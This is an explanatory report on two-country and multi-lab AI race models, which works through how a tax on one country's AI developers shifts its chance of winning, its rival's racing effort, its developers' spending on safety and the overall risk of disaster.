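# One country taxing its AI developers while a rival does not: what two-country race models show

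## What is a one-sided AI tax in a race model?

A one-sided AI tax is a tax that one country puts on its own AI developers while a rival country does not tax its own. The tax makes development more expensive in the taxing country, which slows that country and improves the rival's relative position. Whether the world ends up safer depends on how both countries then behave. Researchers study this with race models, small mathematical games in which two or more sides compete to build a powerful technology first.

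Few of these papers explicitly model a national tax. Han and colleagues (2021) studied taxes that punish unsafe development, but Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that this work left out international competition. Most of the models' implications for a government that taxes alone therefore come from games about related policies and from calculations with their formulas.

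### The parts of a race model

In a race model, two sides compete for a prize, which may be profit, military power or the security of getting there first. Each side chooses its effort, meaning the resources it puts into advancing capability, which make it faster. It also chooses its care, meaning the resources or time it puts into making its system safe, which slows it somewhat. A rule turns these choices into each side's probability of winning. The rule's decisiveness is how strongly a small lead affects the outcome, from shifting the odds to settling the race. The model also includes a possible disaster, which becomes more likely as care falls and harms both sides even if only one caused it.

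Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A best response is the choice that serves a side best given the other side's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

In a small example that leaves out care and disaster, two countries compete for a prize worth 100. Effort costs 1 per unit, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the rival spends 4, a country does best to spend 16, which gives it an 80% chance of the prize and an expected gain of 64 after costs. If the rival spends 16, the best response rises to 24. In general, the best response is the square root of 100 times the rival's effort, minus the rival's effort. The two countries are in equilibrium when both spend 25, because neither can then gain by changing its own spending.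 Each wins half the time and gains 25 on average. If both spent 5, each would still win half the time and would gain 45 on average, but either could do better by spending more, so the low-effort outcome does not last.

### Racing to the Precipice

Much of this literature descends from a model of how much care AI developers take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, describes several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its care, so skipping precautions raises its score. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works as intended;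 otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, and 1 minus its enmity if another team does. Enmity is how bad a team thinks it would be for a competitor to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a competitor's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

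When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its care equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader sets its care at 0.4. The laggard can overtake only by dropping its own care below 0.2, which would give it a chance of just under 0.2 at a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 0.4 chance of getting 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore stops at 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster, even though it started ahead.

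When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that takes slightly less care becomes slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With two teams, these effects balance when care equals μ divided by twice the enmity. When μ and enmity are both 1, the formulas give a 50% risk of disaster, compared with about 67% when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising. They also found, more intuitively, that the risk falls when enmity is lower and when raw capability matters more relative to corner-cutting.

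The model leaves out much that a tax would affect. It has no governments, and so no national policy. Teams neither choose their capability nor pay for it, so there is no price for a tax to raise. At best, one can treat the tax as a cut in the taxed side's capability. The teams also choose only once and go straight to the equilibrium, so no team can fall behind, catch up or change course in response to the other side. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several such gaps, including the lack of a dynamic process and of enmities that differ between teams, but judged the simple version enough for useful insights.

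### A race with a price in it

Jensen and colleagues added the missing price by having each player buy compute, the computing power used to build AI systems, at a fixed price per unit. Each player then divides its compute between performance (effort, in the terms used above) and safety (care). Performance rises with the compute spent on it: p = B·X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, where X<sub>p</sub> is that compute and B and β are constants. Safety follows a similar law, s = A·X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>·p<sup>−θ</sup>, where X<sub>s</sub> is the compute spent on safety and A, α and θ are constants. The last factor matters most because, if θ is positive, a more powerful system is harder to make safe, and a developer that raises performance must spend more on safety to keep it at the same level.

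A player's win probability is its share of total performance, so the player who is behind always has some chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the player with the highest score always wins. If no disaster happens, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by a fixed amount, and both players pay for their compute whatever happens. The equations have no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria by computer.

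The model was also run under two assumptions about which side can cause a disaster, and much of the debate over one-sided restraint depends on which is right. Under winner-only risk, only the side that wins the race can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues had assumed. Under shared risk, either side's development can cause a disaster that harms both, so a careless loser is as dangerous as a careless winner.

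Suppose, using invented figures, that the taxing country's precautions would prevent a disaster 90% of the time and its rival's 70% of the time, and that each country has an even chance of winning. Under winner-only risk, the overall chance of disaster is the average of 10% and 30%, or 20%. Under shared risk, both sides must avoid disaster, which happens 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), so the risk is 37%. Now suppose the taxing country's chance of winning drops to 30% while both sides take the same care as before. Winner-only risk rises to 24%, but shared risk stays at 37% because both systems get built whoever wins. Under shared risk, a tax can therefore change the risk only by changing how much care at least one side takes.

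### What the tax changes

In a race model with a price for compute or research, a one-sided tax raises that price for one country only. Before the tax, both countries pay 1 per unit. Afterwards, the taxing country pays 1 + t and the rival still pays 1. If t is 0.25, an unchanged budget buys 20% less, but the developer may also change its budget or how it divides it between effort and care. Jensen and colleagues come close to this case when they hold one player's price at 1 and vary the other's, though they studied subsidies, which lower the price, whereas a tax raises it.

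Some actual taxes fit the definition better than others. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs distinguishes a FLOP tax, which falls on computing power, from a token tax, which falls on the use of AI, and the FLOP tax is the closer match. A tax on AI revenue reduces the prize instead of raising the developer's costs. In a model without a disaster, taking 20% of the winnings changes the developer's incentives exactly as a t of 0.25 would. If the model includes a disaster, however, the revenue tax reduces the winner's gain but not the loss from a disaster, so avoiding one counts for more in the developer's decision.

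An ordinary profits tax may do very little. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no US federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, and that tax breaks help finance the current boom. For the United States, the first part of any tax t might simply be the withdrawal of a subsidy.

No national tax on AI compute, tokens or developers appears to have been in force anywhere by early December 2026, though members of the US Congress had proposed several. Governments wanted to tax AI but could not settle on what to tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The most direct proposal is a House bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced on August 6 and referred to two committees. It would tax tokens, the word-sized pieces of data that language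 models process. Large AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and the rate would rise with unemployment, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would collect newly issued shares until the government held half of each large AI company, rather than charge per unit of compute. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would put a price on "computational processing", according to Leahey (2026). A July bill from Senator Mark Warner would stop companies from deducting the full cost of AI data-centre property at once, according to the Tax Foundation. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a state tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use, which Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*,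 believe is the first of its kind in the US. The nearest European proposal is a 3% levy in the draft EU budget for 2028–2034, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*. It would apply to turnover from digital services, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026), so it is hardly a tax on AI development.

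### Stand-ins for the tax

Models of a one-sided price rise, pause or cap on research can be used to study a one-sided tax. In a game where both sides choose once, the rival responds only to the effort and care of the taxing country's developers. If a cap and a tax lead those developers to act the same way, the rival's best response is also the same.

The closest substitute for a tax is a price rise, which works like a tax but raises no revenue. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the extra money a player pays leaves the game, whereas a real treasury would collect it and could spend it. Faivre and Cen list funding AI oversight among the main reasons for such a tax. Some of the revenue could therefore pay for care, which a price rise alone does not capture.

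A pause is much blunter than a tax because it stops work for a set number of months, during which the developer cannot choose how much development to do. Pause models add time to the analysis, including the catch-up time, which is the number of months a leader could halt before the laggard draws level. A tax slows development without stopping it, so calculating the delay in months requires a separate estimate of how much a given tax t reduces its speed.

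A developer under a research cap cannot exceed it, however alarming the rival's progress becomes, but a developer under a tax can pay and continue. A cap is therefore a firmer commitment to restraint. A cap on capability research also does not restrict safety work, while a tax on all compute makes safety work more expensive, at least where that work needs compute.

People who agree that one-sided restraint puts a country at a disadvantage in the race draw opposite conclusions from it. Some argue that taxing one country's AI developers makes a less careful rival more likely to win, and that this makes a disaster more likely.

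Others argue that the rival eases off once it is less threatened. A country with no close competitor can slow down and take more care, so the total risk may fall even though the rival becomes more likely to win.

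## How does the tax change how hard each country races and who is likely to win?

In the standard economic model of a two-sided race, a tax on one country's developers always lowers that country's chance of winning. The rival puts in less effort if it was level or ahead before the tax, but if it was behind, it puts in more because the tax makes the leader easier to catch.

### The two-country contest

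The model is the same one used in the earlier spending example, where a country's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Economists call it a lottery contest. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón solves it for any number of contenders with different costs. Here there are two: country A, which taxes its developers, and its rival, country B.

Both countries want a prize worth V. Country A makes an effort x<sub>A</sub> at a cost of c<sub>A</sub> per unit, and country B makes an effort x<sub>B</sub> at c<sub>B</sub> per unit. A's expected payoff is its chance of the prize minus what it spends:

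V·x<sub>A</sub>/(x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub>) − c<sub>A</sub>·x<sub>A</sub>

Country A keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to A's expected winnings, and country B does the same. That gives two conditions:

V·x<sub>B</sub>/(x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub>)² = c<sub>A</sub>

V·x<sub>A</sub>/(x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub>)² = c<sub>B</sub>

Dividing the first by the second gives x<sub>B</sub>/x<sub>A</sub> = c<sub>A</sub>/c<sub>B</sub>. A country with half its rival's cost therefore makes twice the effort, and the two end up spending the same amount of money. Adding the conditions together shows that total effort is V/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>). The rest follows:

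- A's effort is V·c<sub>B</sub>/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)²
- B's effort is V·c<sub>A</sub>/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)²
- A's win probability is c<sub>B</sub>/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)

Corchón proves that no other equilibrium exists.

A tax at rate t multiplies c<sub>A</sub> by 1 + t. A's odds of winning, meaning its chance divided by the rival's, equal c<sub>B</sub>/c<sub>A</sub>, so the tax divides those odds by 1 + t. A 50% tax turns even odds into odds of 2 to 3, lowering A's chance of winning from 50% to 40%.

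### A 50% tax from three starting positions

The table applies these formulas to a 50% tax on country A, holding the rival's unit cost at 1. The figures are calculated from the formulas and are not published results.

| Country A before the tax | A's unit cost | A's win probability | A's effort | Rival's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 1 → 1.5 | 50% → 40% | 0.25V → 0.16V | 0.25V → 0.24V |
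| Leader | 0.5 → 0.75 | 67% → 57% | 0.444V → 0.327V | 0.222V → 0.245V |
| Laggard | 1.5 → 2.25 | 40% → 31% | 0.16V → 0.095V | 0.24V → 0.213V |

The tax lowers Country A's chance of winning by nine or ten percentage points whether it starts ahead, level or behind. The rival's response depends on the starting positions. It races 4% less hard when the countries start level and 11% less hard when Country A starts behind, but 10% harder when Country A starts ahead.

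The rival's reaction to the tax also affects country A's chance of winning. If the two countries start level, A's chance falls to about 40%. It would fall to about 39% if only A adjusted its effort, so the rival's easing off raises A's chance by roughly one point. The rival's easing off helps A more when A starts behind; without it, A's chance would fall to about 27%. When A starts ahead, the rival speeds up instead, which pushes A's chance below the 59% it would otherwise have.

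The rival races less hard in two of the three cases, but this never restores the taxing country's odds of winning, because in this model the odds depend only on the two costs.

The tax lowers the two countries' total effort in every case, because that total is V/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>) and the tax raises the denominator. When the leader is taxed, the rival's extra effort offsets only about a fifth of the leader's cut.

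The tax also takes money that would have gone into effort. If the countries start level and Country A imposes a 50% tax, each spends 0.24V. The rival puts all of it into effort, while Country A puts in 0.16V and the other 0.08V goes to its treasury.

### Why the rival works hardest in a close race

The rival's effort also equals V·p<sub>A</sub>·p<sub>B</sub>/c<sub>B</sub>, where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the two countries' win probabilities. The product p<sub>A</sub>·p<sub>B</sub> is largest when both are one half. Extra effort changes the outcome most in a close race and does little for a country that is nearly certain to win or lose.

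The rival therefore tries hardest when the two countries' costs, including the tax, are equal. Taxing a country that is level or behind widens the cost gap, so the rival tries less hard, while taxing a leader narrows the gap and makes the rival try harder.

If the leader has half its rival's cost, a tax of 100% would make the two countries equally likely to win and raise the rival's effort to its maximum of 0.25V. A higher tax would reduce that effort, but the tax would have to reach 300% to bring it back to its original 0.222V. At that point the former leader would have a one in three chance of winning. In this model, a leader would have to give up its lead before a tax alone could make its rival race less hard than it did at the start.

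Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found the same pattern by varying how much each side values the prize. When the underdog values it more, both sides work harder. When the favourite values it more, the favourite works harder and the underdog less hard. A tax on a country's gains from winning lowers its valuation, so taxing the favourite makes it work less hard and the underdog harder, while taxing the underdog makes both work less hard.

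The pattern also holds under rules other than the lottery. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, studied a large family of contests in which each side's performance is partly luck and the better performance wins. In all of them, a side works hardest when its chance of winning is one half, and both sides work less hard when the underdog becomes weaker.

Kirkegaard's results require luck to affect both sides in the same way. They can fail if one side's methods depend more on luck than the other's, which might well be true of two countries taking different technical approaches to AI. The results also give only the direction of each side's response. Total effort can rise or fall as a contest becomes more unequal, so the fall found above comes from the lottery contest and does not hold in general.

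### The tax as a commitment

A government that passes a tax commits its developers to less effort before the rival decides what to do. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that if a contender could commit its effort in advance, the favourite would choose more effort than it makes without commitment, and the underdog would choose less.

The reason, as Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) explain in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, is that the favourite raises its effort when the underdog does, while the underdog lowers its effort when the favourite raises its own. Committing to more effort therefore lets the favourite discourage the underdog, and an underdog that commits to less effort leads the favourite to reduce its effort too.

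A tax therefore commits a country to racing less hard, which hurts a leader and helps a laggard if they care only about the prize and the cost of pursuing it. The same formulas can be used to calculate the size of the effect in the three cases above, assuming the government keeps the revenue, so that the tax is no loss to the country as a whole. A leader's expected payoff falls from 0.444V to 0.408V, and a level country's falls slightly, from 0.25V to 0.24V. A laggard's rises from 0.16V to 0.166V, because saving money and facing a rival that races less hard outweigh its lower chance of winning. This gain is tiny, and a tax of about 33% would already achieve all of it.

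Dixit also found that a contender evenly matched with its rival gains nothing from committing to slightly more or less effort. This is why a country level with its rival loses so little here.

Kyung Baik and Jason Shogren, and separately Wolfgang Leininger, later let the two sides choose who moves first. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi report that the underdog then always moves first. If a country's only aim were to win while spending little, a one-sided tax would suit the country that is behind, not the leader.

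Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi then changed one assumption, and much of this no longer held. In their model, effort reduces the value of the prize, so each side's effort harms the other beyond lowering its chance of winning. Even equally matched sides can then gain by committing in advance, and which side is ahead no longer determines who should move first. An AI race in which speed makes disaster more likely is somewhat similar, since racing harder lowers the expected value of the prize for both countries. Dixit's result is therefore a guide to the competitive part of the race but not to the risk of disaster.

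A laboratory experiment in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Favourites who moved first committed to more effort than in the equilibrium without commitment, and underdogs often chose their best response to what the favourite had done. The underdogs' behaviour matters more for a tax, because the prediction that a laggard speeds up when the leader holds back depends on it. But the favourites committed to extra effort rather than restraint, and the subjects were not governments.

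### How decisive a small lead is

So far a country with 60% of the effort has had a 60% chance of winning. A more general rule, which Corchón traces to the economist Gordon Tullock, raises each effort to a power m:

p<sub>A</sub> = x<sub>A</sub><sup>m</sup>/(x<sub>A</sub><sup>m</sup> + x<sub>B</sub><sup>m</sup>)

The power m sets how decisive the contest is. At m = 0 effort makes no difference, and at m = 1 the contest is the lottery again. As m rises, the same small advantage in effort brings a larger advantage in the odds. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) build on this rule in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* to model rivalries in which two sides with unequal costs fight several battles at once.

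The countries still spend equal amounts, so country A's effort relative to B's is still c<sub>B</sub>/c<sub>A</sub>. A's odds of winning are now that ratio raised to the power m, so a tax divides them by (1 + t)<sup>m</sup>. Each country's effort is m·p<sub>A</sub>·p<sub>B</sub>·V divided by its own unit cost.

If the two countries start level, a 50% tax cuts the taxing country's chance of winning from 50% to 45% when m is 0.5, 40% when m is 1 and 35% when m is 1.5. The rival reduces its effort by about 1%, 4% and 9% respectively. A more decisive race therefore strengthens the arguments both for and against restraint, because the rival eases off more but the taxing country also gives up more of its chance of winning.

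These simple formulas apply only up to a decisiveness of about 1.54. Above that, the taxing country would lose money on average at the effort the formula assigns to it, so it would do better to drop out. But the rival would then barely need to try, which would make it profitable for the taxing country to re-enter. As a result, no fixed pair of efforts is stable in that range.

Nobody has measured m for a race between countries to build advanced AI. It is probably low where a latecomer can copy the winner or sell to different customers, and high where the winner can lock the latecomer out.

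### A head start measured in months

Policy debates usually measure a lead in months, so effort in the contest model must be converted into time before the results can inform those debates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides such a conversion, though it models competition between AI companies, not countries. Three labs race through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's effort is the share of its computing power that it chooses to devote to capability research. The share for safety is fixed at 5%.

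A lab's chance of winning the commercial prize depends on when it arrives. For any two labs, the odds are

p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub> = e<sup>κ(T<sub>B</sub> − T<sub>A</sub>)</sup>

where T<sub>A</sub> and T<sub>B</sub> are the arrival dates in months and κ plays the part of decisiveness. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.08 and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55%, compared with 33% when all three are level.

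Each country's chance of winning depends only on the gap in months here, whereas in the lottery contest it depends on the ratio of efforts. If both countries lose a month, their chances stay the same.

The next step is from research to months. In Gan's model the arrival date T(x) at a research share x satisfies

e<sup>γT(x)</sup> = 1 + (x<sub>0</sub>/x)<sup>ε</sup>·(e<sup>γT<sub>0</sub></sup> − 1)

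With a starting research share x<sub>0</sub> of 50% and a takeoff period T<sub>0</sub> of 18 months, halving the research share to 25% delays arrival by only 4.1 months, to 22.1 months. This assumes that the exponent ε is 0.5 and that research capacity grows at a rate γ that doubles it every year.

The delay is short for two reasons. First, research has diminishing returns, so a lab with half the computing power still works at about 71% of the pace. Second, the lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more of it at each later stage than a faster lab would have had.

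In a race between two evenly matched countries, a delay of 4.1 months would cut the delayed country's chance of winning from 50% to about 42% if its rival changed nothing, as calculated here from Gan's formulas. In the lottery contest, halving effort against an unchanged rival cuts the chance to 33%. How much a given cut in research lowers a country's chance therefore depends heavily on whether speed is proportional to effort.

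A tax on chips might slow the growth of computing power instead of shifting how labs use it, but the result would be much the same. Under Gan's equations, a country whose computing power doubled every nine months rather than every six would arrive at 20.7 months, a delay of 2.7 months.

These figures describe what Gan calls a scenario, not a forecast. He takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He did not estimate κ from data but chose the value that makes three racing labs devote half their computing power to research, which is itself an assumption. When he varied that share, the length of the takeoff period and the make-up of the danger, the fitted κ ranged from about 0.06 to 0.10, so a year's head start would multiply the odds by about 2.1 to 3.2.

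The value of κ also affects how hard everyone races. At the baseline κ, labs in Gan's model put 50% of their computing power into research. Halving κ lowers that share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to the 95% ceiling.

A head start also requires secrecy. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would advance together and none could get ahead. Applied to countries, this would mean that a one-sided tax slows both without changing either's odds of winning. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely, and the delay restores part of the head start. Still, a taxing country loses less ground to a rival that publishes its methods than to one that keeps them secret.

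### When one lab holds back

Gan also calculated what happens when one of the three labs commits to a lower research share and the other two respond freely. Before that commitment, each lab uses 50% of its computing power for research and has a one in three chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 75%. The win probabilities in the table were calculated for this report from Gan's formulas; the other figures are his.

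| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's win probability | Disaster risk, one lab restrained | Disaster risk, all three restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

The lowest share, 0.06%, is the common share that would maximise the labs' joint payoff. A single lab that adopts it practically withdraws from the race. Its rivals cut their shares from 50% to 35%, but because of diminishing returns they still arrive after about 20 months instead of 18. The lab's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that binding every lab to the same limit would achieve.

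This supports both sides of the argument over restraint, though not equally. The rivals do slow down, but much less than the restrained lab, which loses nearly all its chance of winning.

The easing off looks weaker in this example than it would in a race between two countries, because the example has three labs. When one withdraws, the other two still compete with each other, and Gan's equations imply that each one's proportional gain from arriving a month earlier falls by only a tenth. In a two-country race with the same prize, the rival has no other competitor. If the taxing country fell from level to a year behind, the rival's gain from arriving a month earlier would drop by about a third.

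That assumes the rival country acts as one player. A country with several competing AI companies would look more like Gan's three labs, because a foreign tax would not stop those companies from racing each other.

### When a rival slows and when it speeds up

Rivals do not always slow down in Gan's model. Each lab keeps an enterprise value B whether it wins or loses, provided there is no disaster, and the winner also receives a prize Π. When N equal labs are racing and one of them holds back slightly, the others slow down if

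Π/B > N(N − 2)

With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times the enterprise value for rivals to slow in response to a small restraint. Gan's baseline is exactly at that threshold, so a very small restraint produces no response and only larger ones make the rivals slow. With two labs the threshold is zero, so two equal sides always meet the condition and a rival that starts level always eases off, as it does in the lottery contest.

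Countries are rarely level, however, and Gan states the condition only for equal labs. The version for two unequal sides is worked out here from his appendix. Let p be the rival's chance of winning. Its proportional gain from arriving one month earlier is κ times

q(p) = Π·p(1 − p)/(B + Π·p)

The taxing country's delay raises p. If q falls as p rises, speed has become less rewarding and the rival slows down. Gan gives the slope of q, which has the same sign as B(1 − 2p) − Π·p². It is negative, and the rival slows, when

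Π/B > (1 − 2p)/p²

Setting p to 1/N gives Gan's original condition. If the rival has at least an even chance of winning, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the rival always slows. A rival with a 40% chance slows if the prize is worth more than 1.25 times the enterprise value, while for a rival with a 20% chance the prize must be worth more than 15 times the enterprise value. Rivals that are far behind therefore tend to speed up when the leader is held back.

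This matches the lottery contest's result except for the dividing line. In the lottery contest, every rival with less than an even chance of winning speeds up when the leader is taxed. With Gan's prize of three times the enterprise value, only rivals with less than a one in three chance do. The two models therefore disagree about rivals whose chance is between one in three and one in two. This disagreement matters because many people would put the present runner-up in AI in that range.

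The results differ because going faster has a different downside in each model. In the lottery contest, a country pays for effort in money, at a price that does not depend on its chance of winning. In Gan's model, going faster raises the chance of a disaster that destroys everything the lab expects to have. A rival that has become more likely to win has more to lose, which gives it a reason to slow down that is absent from the lottery contest. If the prize is small compared with the enterprise value, winning barely changes how much the lab has to lose, and the dividing line moves back to an even chance.

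The condition describes small changes around a starting point. It also has the limits of Gan's model, in which labs choose a research share once and keep it. The calculation therefore leaves out how a country could change course after seeing its rival fall behind or catch up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states rather than labs and finds a cruder version of the same split. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses, and its chance of winning depends on the gap in capability. Taking precautions slows a state down, and the paper describes safety as "a tax on capability". Under some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the pause has opened a small window for overtaking. The laggard in the lottery contest responds the same way. But a state in this model can only race at full speed or stop, so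 it cannot ease off partly as Gan's labs do. A rival stops only if it thinks the disaster would be bad enough.

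## Does the tax make the taxed country's own developers more careful?

A one-sided tax on computing power leads the taxed country's developers to buy less of it for both safety and capability. Their systems can still become safer, because less capable systems may be easier to make safe. Whether they do depends mostly on how quickly systems get harder to make safe as they become more capable, and partly on how close the race is.

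### How a developer divides its compute

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, performance p and safety s depend on the compute spent on each:

p = B·X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = A·X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>·p<sup>−θ</sup>

The constants A and B set how productive safety work and performance work are, respectively. The exponents give the effects of small percentage changes. Putting 1% more compute into performance raises performance by about β%, and putting 1% more into safety raises safety by about α%. Each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by about θ%.

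Jensen and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean the burden that θ measures, not a government levy. This burden can be zero or even negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was capable but unsafe, so in that market performance and safety may improve together. For AI in general, they think a high θ is probably more likely, though they did not estimate it.

Safety s is expressed as odds. A value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1 that the developer's system causes no disaster, or an 80% chance. If σ is the overall chance of a safe outcome and q is the developer's chance of winning, its expected payoff under shared risk is

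σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(X<sub>s</sub> + X<sub>p</sub>)

where d is its loss in a disaster, r is the price of compute and the prize for winning is 1.

A handicap weakens a developer's motive for care under both risk rules, but much more under winner-only risk. Under shared risk, a developer's precautions protect its chance at the prize and also spare it the loss d, whoever wins, so their value is proportional to q + d, where q is its chance of winning. Under winner-only risk, precautions matter only if the developer wins, so their value is proportional to q·(1 + d). If d is 1, a tax lowers q from 50% to 40%, and the rival changes nothing, the value of the developer's precautions falls by about 7% under shared risk and by 20% under winner-only risk. These figures follow from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

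### When both sides pay more

Jensen and colleagues found that when the two sides are identical, raising the compute price for both makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and the price rise makes a developer halve both kinds of compute. Halving safety compute multiplies safety by 0.71. Halving performance compute also multiplies performance by 0.71, which makes the system easier to secure. If θ is 0.5, this gain is too small to offset the loss of safety compute, and safety falls by 16%. Starting odds of 4 to 1 become about 3.4 to 1, so the chance of a safe outcome drops from 80% to 77%. If θ is 2, the gain is larger than the loss, and safety rises by 41%, which raises the chance to 85%. In general, scaling all compute by a factor c multiplies safety by c<sup>α − θβ</sup>.

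Developers don't have to cut both kinds of compute equally, so the scaling argument is only a guide to the equilibrium. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically instead of proving them. For many values of the constants, they had a computer adjust each side's choice to the other's until neither changed, and they accepted a claim if it held every time.

A more direct argument, which the paper does not give, also supports this claim. If each developer's choices are expressed as money spent, so that compute is money divided by price, the price cancels out of the win probabilities and remains only as a factor r<sup>θβ − α</sup> multiplying A. Raising everyone's price is therefore equivalent to changing how productive safety work is. With α and β at 0.5, a 50% price rise acts like a 22% gain in safety productivity when θ is 2, and like an 18% loss when θ is 0. This also holds for unequal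 sides, as long as they share exponents.

Developers may offset part of a safety gain by going faster. In Gan's model of three labs, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk of disaster from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't speed up. But they respond by raising the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

### When only one side pays more

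Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing a one-sided tax when they varied only one player's compute price. As that price fell, a safe outcome at first became less likely, unless θ was low. The chance of a safe outcome then rose towards 100% as the price fell further and the player's advantage became overwhelming.

If the two countries are identical, the threshold for a common price rise also applies to a small one-sided tax. A small tax has the same effect on total safety whichever country pays it, so taxing one country moves the total in the same direction as taxing both, by half as much. This argument too is an inference from the model's symmetry and is not in the paper.

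It does not show who becomes safer. The table shows what a 50% tax does to country A when the countries start level and each country's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The table assumes shared risk, a disaster whose harm equals the value of the prize, and α and β of 0.5. The figures come from solving the equations of Jensen and colleagues and are not published results.

| θ | A's compute for safety | A's compute for performance | Disaster risk from A's system | Disaster risk from the rival's system | A's win probability |
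|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −26% | −35% | 5.0% → 5.8% | 5.0% → 5.0% | 50% → 45% |
| 1 | −35% | −34% | 5.0% → 5.0% | 5.0% → 4.9% | 50% → 45% |
| 2 | −38% | −26% | 5.0% → 4.7% | 5.0% → 4.9% | 50% → 46% |

Country A buys less safety compute in every row. Its system becomes noticeably safer only when θ is 2, even though A cuts safety compute most there. The system is also less capable, and at that θ the lost capability removes more danger than the lost safety work would have prevented. When θ is 0, A cuts its safety budget less than its performance budget, yet its system becomes more dangerous.

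A government that judged its tax by how much developers spend on safety, or by safety's share of their compute, would therefore draw the wrong conclusion in both cases. The tax always reduces care in these examples if care means resources, but it can raise care if that means the odds that the finished system is safe.

Taxing one country has a small effect either way. It raises the chance that at least one system causes a disaster from 9.8% to 10.4% when θ is 0, and lowers it to 9.4% when θ is 2. A 50% tax on both countries would change it about twice as much, to 11.1% when θ is 0 and 9.1% when θ is 2.

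The model is less reliable when taxes are very high, because it does not let a player leave the race. Jensen and colleagues warn that it probably handles such cases poorly. If θ is 0, an ever higher tax drives A's safety compute towards zero, and the formula then makes a disaster from A's system almost certain, even though that system can do hardly anything. If θ is above 0, an extreme tax makes such a disaster very unlikely, because a system with almost no capability is easy to secure. But the tax would have to be enormous to do this. At a θ of 0.5, the risk from A's system is still about 7% at a tenfold price, up from 5%.

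### Why a tax is not a subsidy in reverse

Most of the one-sided results in the paper concern subsidies. A tax on country A and a subsidy to its rival both raise A's price relative to the rival's and ease the competitive pressure on the rival, but only the subsidy also makes the rival's safety work cheaper. For example, A pays twice what the rival pays if a tax doubles A's price from 1 to 2 while the rival still pays 1, or if a subsidy halves the rival's price to 0.5 while A still pays 1.

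Taxing a country's own developers differs from subsidising the rival's only in that everyone pays twice as much under the tax. By the earlier result about common prices, with α and β at 0.5, this doubling is equivalent to making safety work 41% more productive if θ is 2, and 29% less productive if θ is 0. A finding that subsidising the rival improves safety is therefore too optimistic about a tax when θ is low and may be too pessimistic when θ is high.

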